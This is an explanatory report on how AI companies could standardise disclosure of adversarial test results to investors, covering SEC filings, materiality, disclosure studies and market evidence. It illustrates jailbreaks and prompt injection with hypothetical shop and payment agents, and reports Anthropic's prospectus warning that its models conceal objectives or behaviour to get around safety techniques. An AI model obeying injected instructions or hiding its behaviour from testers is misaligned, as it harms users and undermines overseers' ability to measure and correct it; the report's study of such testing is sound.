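# Standardised company disclosure of AI adversarial testing: what to report and how investors can use it

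## Adversarial testing and company reporting: the basics

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or break its rules, so that its developer learns of the weaknesses before attackers do. AI companies do a good deal of it and publish some of the results, each in its own format. Calls to standardise that reporting go back to 2024. Under the proposal aimed at investors, every company would publish the same few facts about its tests, so that shareholders and regulators could compare them across companies and years. The proposal uses terms from both computer security and securities law, and few people know the vocabulary of both.

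### What the testers do

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. American planners kept the colours through the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up "red teams" to probe classified computer systems. Few people in AI knew the term before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

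A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its safeguards should refuse. For example, a shop uses a chatbot on its website as a customer-service agent, which answers questions, looks up orders and can issue vouchers. The shop has told the agent never to give a customer more than $10, but one customer words a request in a way that gets it to issue a $50 voucher.

Another customer asks the same agent which kettle to buy. The agent reads the product reviews, where somebody has planted a sentence telling AI systems to recommend a particular brand, and it recommends that brand. This is called a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads divert it from its user's task. The customer did nothing wrong and will probably never notice. Few such cases will lead to complaints, so the shop has to look for them itself.

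Testing what a model can do is different because everyone involved wants the system to succeed. The shop might give its agent 200 old enquiries, count the correct answers, and expect much the same score if it ran the test again next week. In an adversarial test, somebody is working against the system, so the result depends on that person as well as on the software. Ten failures in a thousand attempts may indicate good robustness, meaning that the agent keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail. The same result may also mean that the testers were bored and short of time. Nobody can tell which from the number alone, and that is much of the case for publishing more than a single number.

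In practice, the line between red teaming and other kinds of testing is unclear. In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) counts an OpenAI study as red teaming even though it largely tested what the model can do, namely whether GPT-4 made information about known biological threats easier to get. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study based on 26 interviews and three public testing events, note that people sometimes reserve the word "adversarial" for malicious behaviour and sometimes apply it to any stress test, including tests for bias or factual accuracy. Two companies can therefore both report that they red-teamed a product when they did quite different work.

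### One campaign from start to finish

A campaign begins with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what access, skill and budget they have, and what they want. For the voucher agent, the attacker might be an ordinary customer who wants cheaper goods and has a free evening and only the chat window, or a professional fraudster whose software sends thousands of messages an hour. An agent that resists the customer may still fail against the fraudster, so a result means little unless the reader knows which one the testers imitated. Companies can underestimate or overestimate attackers. According to Majumdar and colleagues, most AI experts fail to consider insiders, while real attacks are often cruder than those in academic papers.

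In the usual routine, as Singh and colleagues describe it, an organisation then assembles a group of people, gives them access to the system and asks them to draw out unwanted behaviour, mostly by typing prompts or having software generate them. Lee found that companies recruit specialists through open invitations and also hire crowdworkers from platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The choice of testers affects which problems they find. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out the trade-offs in an overview that Lazzaro (2024) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*. Subject experts examine one kind of threat in depth, but their work is hard to scale and often yields isolated failures that reveal little about a model's safety in ordinary use. A language model that writes the attacks covers a wide range of risks quickly.

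The testers must next decide which attempts succeeded. Suppose the agent promises a $50 voucher but the checkout rejects the code. The testers need a rule for that case before they start counting, or they will tend to count it in whichever way suits them. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under stated conditions. Whether a company counts attempts or goals can change the figure enormously. If a tester's only goal is to get a voucher, and only the last of 40 attempts succeeds, the rate is 2.5% when counted by attempts and 100% when counted by goals.

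The developer then fixes the problems the testers found. It can retrain the model, add a filter, or remove the agent's power to issue anything above $10. The last option works almost regardless of how persuasive a customer is. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and verify that the fix has not caused new problems; they argue that red teaming without these steps is only a performance. The last step is therefore a retest, in which the testers repeat the old attacks, try some new ones, and check that honest customers still get their $10 vouchers. Even these results go out of date, because attackers learn and the developer keeps changing the product.

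### Where companies report

Companies with shares listed in the United States report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what they tell investors. The SEC posts their annual, quarterly and event-driven filings on EDGAR, a free public database. AI developers also publish system cards, which originated in the research community and have no defined status in securities law.

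| Document | When it appears | What it contains | Who mainly reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form S-1 | Before a company first sells shares to the public | The registration statement, with the prospectus inside it | People deciding whether to buy shares in the offering |
| Form 10-K | Once a year | The business, its main risks, management's account of the year, audited financial statements | Shareholders, analysts, SEC staff |
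| Form 10-Q | After each of the first three quarters of the financial year | A shorter update on much the same topics | Analysts and shareholders following changes |
| Form 8-K | For most events, within four business days | One significant event, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a chief executive | Traders, analysts, journalists |
| System card | Usually when a developer releases a model | The model's capabilities, tests and safeguards | Researchers, business customers, journalists, regulators |

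How far a reader can rely on a company's test results depends partly on where the company publishes them. According to the SEC's investor guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the accuracy of both forms. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements in them, as well as the omission of material information needed to keep a statement from being misleading. The SEC does not vouch for the contents. A system card is published without the two officers' certifications, and no SEC rule sets the order of its topics or how it presents its figures.

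In the 10-K, adversarial test results fit better in management's discussion of the year than in the more obvious place, the list of risk factors, where companies warn investors of things that could harm the business. A test result is mostly evidence of how well a company is dealing with a risk. The SEC tells investors that, in practice, companies use the risk factors to describe the risks themselves and say little there about how they deal with them. In management's discussion, managers may explain what they are doing about the main risks.

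The other forms leave room for information they don't specifically list. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* lists the events that require a filing, but it also identifies an item a company may use to report anything else it considers important. For a company about to sell shares, the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* names the S-1 as the typical form, and the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* adds that the company must include any other information needed to keep its disclosures from being misleading. A company may therefore still need to mention AI tests even though the forms have no line headed "AI tests".

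Companies may no longer have to report quarterly. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting them replace the 10-Q with a half-yearly Form 10-S. The plan was still a proposal in late November, when a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms. A company that chose this option would file two regular reports a year instead of four, leaving a long gap between reports for a product that changes as often as an AI model does.

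### What "material" means

Securities law uses materiality as the threshold for what companies must disclose. The U.S. Supreme Court set the test in 1976, in TSC Industries v. Northway. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. It is enough to show that the fact would have carried real weight in the investor's decision, even if it would not have changed that decision.

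In that case, TSC's shareholders were voting on a deal with another company, National. The document they received did not mention that two of National's nominees chaired TSC's board and its executive committee, but it did state prominently that National owned 34% of TSC's shares and had put forward five of its ten directors. Given the mix of information shareholders already had about National's influence, the Court refused to hold that the missing titles were material as a matter of law and left the question for trial. By the same reasoning, a test result that would shock investors who had heard nothing about a weakness may add little for those the company has already warned.

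In Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano (2011), the Court unanimously declined to set a statistical threshold below which companies can safely stay silent. A drug maker had argued that reports of side effects could never be material unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, the justices looked instead at the source, content and context of the reports and at what the company had been telling the public. Proskauer, another law firm, notes that the Court applied the 1976 test here to a claim of securities fraud rather than a shareholder vote.

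Whether an attack success rate is material depends on what the agent can do and how much the company relies on it for revenue. A 2% rate matters little for an agent that gives out $10 vouchers, but it could matter a great deal for one that can move money out of customers' bank accounts and is sold by a company with little other revenue. Even when a rate is material, there may be no rule yet that requires the company to publish it.

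### The proposal and its origins

The proposal asks companies to publish four groups of facts in a standard form:

- **Scale:** how many attacks the testers made, against which systems, and with how much effort.
- **Frequency:** how often the company tests, and when it last did so.
- **Outcomes:** how many attacks succeeded, how serious the failures were, and which of them the company has repaired.
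- **Provenance:** where the attacks, the test data and the testers came from, and whether the developer had seen the tests before.

The groups depend on one another. If the shop announces that only 1% of attacks on its agent succeeded, a reader will want to know how many attacks were tried, whether the test predates the current version, and whether the shop's own staff wrote the attacks.

Most of these elements predate investors' interest in them. On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (quoted by Singh and colleagues). The order required developers of powerful models to share their test results with the government, and it told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write rigorous standards for the tests. President Trump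 revoked the order in January 2025, so its requirements no longer apply, but Majumdar and colleagues give a working definition that is almost the same.

While the order was in force, people began to ask what the reports should look like. In March 2024 Lee, then an undergraduate at Stanford, objected that companies were deciding for themselves how much to share about their tests and the fixes that followed. In her essay, she called for a central body that would receive the test results and detailed logs of the fixes, and compare one model with another. She also worried that attackers could use published findings as a blueprint. That June Anthropic complained that without standard practices it was hard to put results in context or compare models objectively. When Lazzaro reported this, the federal standards had not arrived, and there was no sign of when they would.

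Shareholders hardly figured in any of this work. Lee wrote about regulators and the public, and Anthropic addressed its recommendations to policymakers. The version for investors keeps most of the content, but investors have little use for technical logs and need figures that stay comparable over several years.

Investors now have a more direct stake in this reporting. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion. They opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and lost part of that gain in the afternoon. Investors bought the shares despite fears of an AI bubble and public anxiety about the technology, the Associated Press reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest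 IPO* (2026).

Other listed companies also build frontier models, the most capable of their time. Alphabet and Meta have filed annual reports for years, and SpaceX, which has an AI division, went public in June, but all three have large businesses outside AI. Anthropic mainly sells the use of its models, so a weakness in a model affects most of its business. Its prospectus was written for a single share sale, but the SEC requires every domestic public company to keep filing annual, quarterly and event-driven reports. For each annual report, or 10-K, Anthropic will have to decide what, if anything, to say about that year's adversarial tests, and its chief executive and chief financial officer will have to certify the report.

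## What companies tell investors today

Anthropic will find little to copy in other companies' annual reports. Researchers have mostly studied whether companies acknowledge AI risks and whether they tell investors after something has gone wrong. Both are less demanding than publishing the results of adversarial tests, so how often companies do them gives a rough upper limit on how much testing is being reported.

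### Admitting that the risk exists

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They took the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900, which let them estimate figures for the top 1,000. They collected an annual report from every company and other publications that discussed AI risks or the company's AI governance, for a total of 539 documents. A language model marked passages that seemed to acknowledge any of 24 risks, and people checked the result for every company and every risk. The researchers also emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied.

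Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks, as did an estimated 62% of the top 1,000. The category closest to adversarial testing is "AI security vulnerabilities", weaknesses that let someone break into an AI system, extract data from it or manipulate its behaviour. Of the largest 100, 15% acknowledged these vulnerabilities, compared with 41% that acknowledged that AI can discriminate. An estimated 2.4% of the top 1,000 acknowledged security vulnerabilities, but because the sample is small, the true share could be about 6%.

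Some of this silence is reasonable, since a mining company may have few AI systems worth attacking. Saeri and colleagues accounted for this with a survey in which 272 AI risk experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk. Even among the largest companies in sectors the experts considered extremely vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, only 26% acknowledged the problem. In moderately vulnerable sectors, the figure was 6%.

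A company that only acknowledges a risk gives investors much less information than one that reports a test result. The shop with the voucher agent could write in its annual report that customers may manipulate its AI systems. That statement would be true whether one attack in three succeeded or one in 10,000, and the shop could make it without having tested anything. A test result shows that the shop has tested the agent and gives investors a rough idea of how often attacks succeed.

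Probably no more than about 15% of companies published attack results in those documents, since doing so would have meant acknowledging the vulnerability. Most of the 15% presumably made only a general statement. The limit is approximate because a jailbreak test about weapons, for example, might have been counted in the separate category for weapons and cyberattacks, which 35% acknowledged.

Companies were more willing to describe what they do about AI risks. Seventy-one of the largest 100 reported at least one protective measure. Saeri and colleagues planned to match each measure to the risk it was meant to reduce, but dropped the idea because the companies gave too little detail. For example, a reader can learn that a company has an AI ethics committee but not whether anyone has checked its chatbot for prompt injection.

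All of this concerns public statements. A company may test its systems thoroughly without disclosing it, and investors cannot tell it from one that does no testing. The researchers say they probably underestimated what companies do in private.

### More warnings, little detail

Warnings about AI have become common in US company filings within a few years. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 10-K filings by over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in filings for 2020 to 43% in filings for 2024. By 2024, every industry in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had AI-related disclosures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026).

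A company needs only one sentence to count towards the 43%, and many wrote little more. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found an average of 2.7 different sentences about AI risk per company in the 2024 filings. About a quarter of all companies (26%) mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business. Some of these companies may face danger from other people's AI, but it's hard to see what AI they could have tested themselves.

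The researchers also read 444 sentences from 50 companies and found that the warnings were most often about legal and competitive risks, including uncertain regulation, intellectual property and the cost of investing in AI. Companies increasingly mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems. Many passages remained generic or left out what the company was doing about the risk. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee similarly called companies' AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent".

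More warnings can even make the filings less informative, because a warning that nearly every company gives doesn't help investors tell careful companies from careless ones. In *Whose Risks Count?*, a comparison of AI incidents with SEC filings, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) describe how this happened with cybersecurity. Companies that warned of cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warning was useful to investors. After the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to include the warning whatever their exposure, and the link weakened. The same may be happening with AI. The paper cites a count in which 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% two years earlier.

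In its 10-K of 29 January 2026, Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". This warning is more specific than most because it names a kind of attack. Allmendinger and colleagues still classed it as hypothetical because it describes something that could happen. Investors would most like to know how often Meta tries such attacks on its own agents and how many succeed, but the passage includes neither figure.

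### After something has gone wrong

Incidents are a harder test of disclosure, because outsiders already know that something happened and can check whether the company told its investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took incidents from 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports, and could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each incident, they searched the company's 8-K, 10-K and 10-Q filings from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific passage they found.

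| Most specific disclosure in the following 12 months | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Chincholikar and Chawla treat the seven incidents in the first two rows (2.3%) as an upper bound. They are cautious about the second row because an independent coder disagreed with all three of its classifications. They also read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the remaining incidents and found no disclosure that their searches had missed.

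Two of the four identified incidents involved large sums. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that relied on an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million related to restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. The other disclosures mostly concerned lawsuits, investigations and regulatory proceedings. The filings identified none of the sample's 57 cases of errors by generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

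Seven cases are too few to show what caused a company to disclose, but in these cases companies reported incidents that had already affected their accounts or led to legal action. A weakness found in a test has usually done neither. If the shop's testers discover that the agent gives away $50 vouchers, and the engineers fix it the next day, the company has no loss to report and no customer has a reason to sue. As testing improves, less of it will therefore appear in filings through these channels.

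None of this shows that the companies broke the law, because Chincholikar and Chawla did not assess whether any incident was material or whether a company had a duty to report it. Some incidents were probably too small to matter to investors, and others were already public through channels the study didn't search, such as earnings calls and company websites. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the sample, but removing the five companies with the most incidents only lowered the share without a specific or legal disclosure from 97.7% to 92.5%.

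Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had warned of a type of harm before it happened. They combined three public databases and found 1,901 incidents for which the company had made filings both before and after. Language models sorted the incidents and the risk factors into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. In 44.5% of cases, the company disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident. In 50%, it did not disclose it before or after. Companies added the relevant type of risk after only 5.2% of incidents.

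Allmendinger and colleagues found no matching warning for half of the incidents, whereas Chincholikar and Chawla found related language for all but 7%. Much of the difference comes from how closely a warning had to match the incident. Chincholikar and Chawla accepted a passage if it named either the kind of technology or the kind of harm, so a sentence about chatbots could count as a warning for almost any chatbot incident. Only 84 of their 278 general passages matched both the technology and the harm. When Allmendinger and colleagues accepted any warning of harm from AI, the share of incidents without a match fell from 50% to 26%. Anyone quoting a figure for how much companies disclose should therefore say what counted as disclosure.

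The two studies' findings on the incidents themselves match closely. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and that only 1% led a company to add details of what had happened to an existing warning.

Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable performance and attacks on AI systems, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's 10-Ks before and after the incident contained a matching warning. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but neither filing contained a warning that matched this harm. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that securities filings cover the risks to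 companies but omit much of the harm to other people.

This is mildly encouraging for adversarial testing, because attacks are in the better-covered group. It also shows the limits of a disclosure written for investors. A test of whether a model helps people spread political falsehoods may matter a good deal to the public, but the company may decide that failing it would cost nothing.

8-Ks add little information about AI risk. In 8-Ks and the equivalent reports by foreign companies, Allmendinger and colleagues found 9,974 passages that mentioned AI, of which 231, or about 2%, disclosed a type of AI risk. The share was about 32% in the risk factors of annual and quarterly reports. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the SEC to specify which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that a company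 must correct for many customers. Such guidance might lead companies to report more incidents, but these examples are all failures in use, so a company could follow it and still publish nothing about its tests.

### What companies volunteer

Companies can also report outside the securities system. In February 2025, the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework, began collecting voluntary reports on how organisations manage AI risks. According to Saeri and colleagues, 24 organisations took part in the first round, and reviewers found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and difficult to compare or verify. Nobody checked the reports independently.

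A second version followed in May 2026, with structured questions in place of open-ended ones and separate questions for companies that develop models and companies that use them. Organisations still don't have to state which risks they face or which measure addresses which risk. According to Saeri and colleagues, a company could complete the form without naming any of its own AI risks. A common form helps readers compare companies only if its questions cover the facts they want to compare.

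### One company, two documents

Anthropic has described its risks at length to both investors and the public. For investors, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The risk factors begin on page 26 and fill 93 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 Meta used when it went public.

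Much of what Anthropic tells investors covers ordinary business risks such as competition and regulation, but it also warns that its technology could endanger humanity. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports a warning that the models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes warnings about misuse, including the use of Anthropic's models to create malware and attack infrastructure.

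Two of the warnings bear directly on testing. Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how far they act as intended) "may decline as a result". In a passage quoted in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), the company also warns that a flaw in today's models could pass into the next ones, because it uses its models to build their successors, and that such flaws may be hard to detect or repair.

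These admissions are useful to investors, who can learn from them that a clean test result may partly reflect a model that hides its faults, and that a weakness can persist in later versions. But the passages Nolan and Carpenter quote contain no figures, so investors can't learn from them how often a model concealed something in a test, or whether that happened more often this year than last.

Without numbers, readers have come to opposite conclusions about the same pages. Mills calls them the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, complains that Anthropic plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. More warnings would be unlikely to settle that disagreement, but a few test results, with the conditions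 under which Anthropic obtained them, would at least give both sides specific evidence to discuss.

Anthropic does publish figures about its safeguards elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report in which the company disclosed that lapse. The lapse was a failure in Anthropic's own operations, not the result of an adversarial test. But unlike the quoted warnings, the disclosure gives the size of a problem that actually occurred, so a reader can ask how long the filters were off, what the contractors were working on, and whether the same thing has happened since.

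The risk report also shows how hard it can be to compare one year with the next. Anthropic had changed its threshold for considering a model dangerous in relation to novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people who want to build them, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the report, Anthropic's models may give such people significant help and still fall short of the new threshold. An investor who read only that the models were below the threshold would not know that it had changed.

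Outsiders may not have checked the contents of these reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, can also demand an external audit of them, but it had not done so when The Next Web covered the matter. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same ones.

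## How test results bear on an investor's decision

An investor who learns that 2% of test attacks on a company's AI agent succeeded still has to work out what this means for the company's profits. A successful test attack does no damage. The company loses money only if an outsider exploits a similar weakness, or if preventing that is expensive.

### From a weakness to a loss

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads and pays its customers' invoices. Its testers find that a prompt injection in an invoice can sometimes divert a payment. If the engineers fix the weakness before a thief finds it, the work takes up their time and may delay a release. If a thief finds it first, the company may have to refund the money and investigate thousands of other payments. Some customers will leave, a regulator may intervene, and the insurer may raise the premium or stop covering AI.

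Shareholders don't always bear the loss. A contract may leave the loss with the customer, and the company then suffers only if customers sue or go elsewhere. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide to corporate reporting, calls for companies to disclose how contracts, warranties and indemnities divide liability between the company and its business partners.

Shareholders may also sue if they think the company misled them about its AI. Strauss and colleagues cite counts of seven such class actions in the United States in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025. A company that called its agent secure while its own tests showed otherwise would clearly risk such a suit.

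### A rough estimate

A simple formula turns a success rate into money:

**Expected monthly loss = tasks handled × share attacked × success rate × loss per success**

Suppose the payment agent handles 10 million tasks a month and attackers interfere with one in 100,000 of them, which makes 100 attacks. If 2% of the attacks succeed and each success costs $50,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a month. If 20% succeed, the expected loss is $1 million a month.

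Over a year, the cost would be $1.2 million or $12 million. Either amount would barely affect a company with $10 billion in annual profit, but $12 million would take more than half the profit of a company that makes $20 million.

| Input | In the example | What an outsider can usually find out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks handled | 10 million a month | A rough figure, if the company publishes its usage |
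| Share attacked | 1 in 100,000 | Very little; even the company sees only the attacks it detects |
| Success rate | 2% | Nothing, unless the company publishes its test results |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | Little, because it depends on private contracts, payment limits and insurance |

A published test result gives investors only a rough estimate of one of the four inputs, because real attackers may be better or worse than the testers. The inputs also affect one another. Thieves prefer targets where they are likely to succeed, so a rise in the success rate from 2% to 20% would probably attract more attacks and increase the loss more than tenfold.

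The formula is more useful for comparing companies than for predicting a loss in dollars. If two companies sell similar agents to similar customers, the unknown inputs are probably similar too. An investor can then conclude that a company with ten times the attack success rate faces roughly ten times the loss, without knowing the size of either loss.

This calculation mostly misses rare, very large losses because they hardly ever appear in the records used to estimate a typical loss. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, summarises a study of more than 12,000 cyber incidents in which the median cost was $170,000, but a few very large losses raised the average to $6 million.

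If each month there were one chance in 1,000 that a single attack would work against all the payment agent's customers at once and cost $1 billion, this would add $1 million to the expected monthly loss, ten times the original estimate. The company could easily operate for decades without such an attack, and its accounts would not show the risk during that time. Even a low average loss would not protect shareholders if one bad month would bankrupt the company. Strauss and colleagues note that judges assessing materiality weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude, so an unlikely but very large loss can still be material.

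### Why a sound company might publish

A company with good test results seems to have good reason to publish them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the theory behind this idea, which economists call "unraveling", in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews it.

Suppose five companies sell payment agents, and the same test would give them attack success rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. If none of them publishes, investors can only assume that each has the average rate, about 15%. The three companies with the lowest rates therefore gain by publishing theirs, even if no regulator requires it. Investors then know that the remaining two average 30%, so the company at 20% publishes as well. Investors can then infer that the one company that hasn't published has a rate of 40%.

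Few companies publish such figures, so something must be hindering disclosure. According to Dranove and Jin, the theory assumes, among other things, that companies know their own quality, that proving it costs nothing, that quality varies along a single scale, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a company discloses nothing. AI testing meets none of these conditions well.

If a company has to pay an outsider to verify its figures, the cost alone can deter it from disclosing them unless its results are above some threshold. Companies with middling results then stay quiet along with those with bad results, and investors can't tell them apart. A company with a good result may also hold back because people will expect a figure next year, when the result could be worse. That worry must be greater for a company that replaces its models several times a year.

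Sometimes all the companies in an industry prefer not to disclose a product's risks. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette makers, who were reluctant to discuss long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because the subject could put people off smoking altogether. Similarly, an AI company that advertises a 1% success rate for attacks also tells customers that attacks on AI agents sometimes succeed.

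Compulsory disclosure may discourage testing. A drug company that must reveal everything it learns about side effects may run fewer studies, and an AI company that must publish every successful attack may hire fewer testers. Companies can also improve their reported results without improving the product. Hospital report cards published by some US states encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. An AI developer could similarly choose easy attacks, so investors have good reason to ask about the scale of the tests and where they came from, as well as their outcome.

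In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave participants tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Over ten rounds, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. When they could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they chose much better than with no information, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems.

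In a market with many poor systems, participants who saw both scores avoided the bad ones, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did about 20% worse than if they had always delegated. The participants were users choosing a tool, and neither score measured robustness, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about investors. It does suggest that one clear figure can help people who would not make full use of a complete set.

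Publishing can also do harm, for instance by helping a competitor. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to warn the public about a dangerous capability it has verified. A warning lets defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories lose most from this, so in the model they withhold warnings more often, and their silence is a sign of strength rather than weakness. An attack success rate probably reveals less about a company's research than news of a dangerous capability does, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary test results.

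Attackers can also draw conclusions when a company discloses nothing. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which a strong defender can prove its strength. The attacker leaves such a defender alone, concludes that any defender without proof is weak, and launches a major attack on it. On average, defenders do worse than they would if none could prove their strength.

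### What share prices show

Most of the evidence on how investors react comes from cyberattacks. Since 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers the 54 reports that 36 companies had filed by November 2025. It compares the share price on the day before each filing with the price five trading days after it. Shares fell by an average of 3.07%. They fell by 7.49% at companies worth less than $2 billion and rose by 0.43% at larger companies.

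These are raw price changes, so they include whatever the rest of the market did that week. An event study estimates how a share would have moved without the news and measures the difference. Maréchal and colleagues did this for cyber incidents that news services reported between 2012 and 2022. Across all incidents, they found an average loss of 0.89%, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for two problems. Similar companies' shares tend to move together, and prices swing more when there is big news. The usual methods overstate the strength of the evidence under these conditions and would have made the loss look significant.

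Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3% of their value, or about $1.9 billion, and companies in the health sector lost 5.2%. Ransomware attacks had no clear effect, and there was only weak evidence that a company's size mattered. Investors seem to care more about what an attacker obtained than about the break-in itself. If they treat AI the same way, an attack success rate will be more useful to them when the company also reports what the successful attacks could reach.

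Much less is known about AI incidents. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) reports an average loss of 21.04% at five US firms, and a loss of 0.13% over three days for the financial industry. With only five firms, one collapse could account for most of the average, so it is not a reliable guide to losses at other companies.

Such effects are hard to measure even with more cases. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that AI news about one company can move share prices across an entire industry. A researcher who uses an industry index to represent normal conditions is therefore comparing the company with a benchmark that has reacted to the same news.

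Maréchal and colleagues summarise a 2010 study by Gordon, Loeb and Sohail, which compared 1,641 firms that voluntarily disclosed information about their security with 19,266 that did not. The firms that disclosed had higher market values. Their shares also had a narrower gap between buying and selling prices, which suggests that traders worried less about what insiders knew. Strauss and colleagues claim, without testing it, that markets reward sound AI governance with cheaper capital. The 2010 study is the best support for that claim, but well-run companies may simply be more willing to talk about security.

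Companies that warn more about risk tend to have a higher cost of capital. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes research in which the amount a company wrote about cyber risk in its 10-K predicted later attacks. Companies that wrote more had higher expected returns, which means investors wanted extra compensation for holding the shares. This measure may have become less useful as warnings about cyber risk became routine.

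*What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that companies that disclose more AI risks have more volatile shares, and that option prices show traders expect larger swings in future. The disclosures may not have caused the volatility, because companies with riskier AI have more to disclose. Executives may still see these results as a reason to say less, but *AI cybersecurity and digital ethics Valuation and portfolio optimisation*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, recommends that companies be specific about how they use AI and control its risks.

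The best evidence that specific statements matter more than boilerplate comes from disclosures about the use of AI, not its risks. Basnet, Elias and colleagues, in *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, studied the business descriptions in 10-Ks from 2005 to 2018 for companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. They classified each mention of AI as a concrete plan, a vague statement or irrelevant. When a company introduced a concrete plan, its Tobin's Q, which compares market value with the value of assets, rose by about 5% over the year. Vague and irrelevant mentions had no significant effect.

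The share price did not react in the three days around the filing, so investors either took longer to absorb the information or learned about the plans elsewhere. Companies with concrete plans also later spent more on research and obtained more patents. Investors may therefore have been valuing the investment rather than the wording, although the researchers argue that the disclosure itself mattered.

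None of these studies tests whether investors respond to an attack success rate or any other figure from adversarial testing. Such a study would need comparable figures from many companies over several years, which companies have not published.

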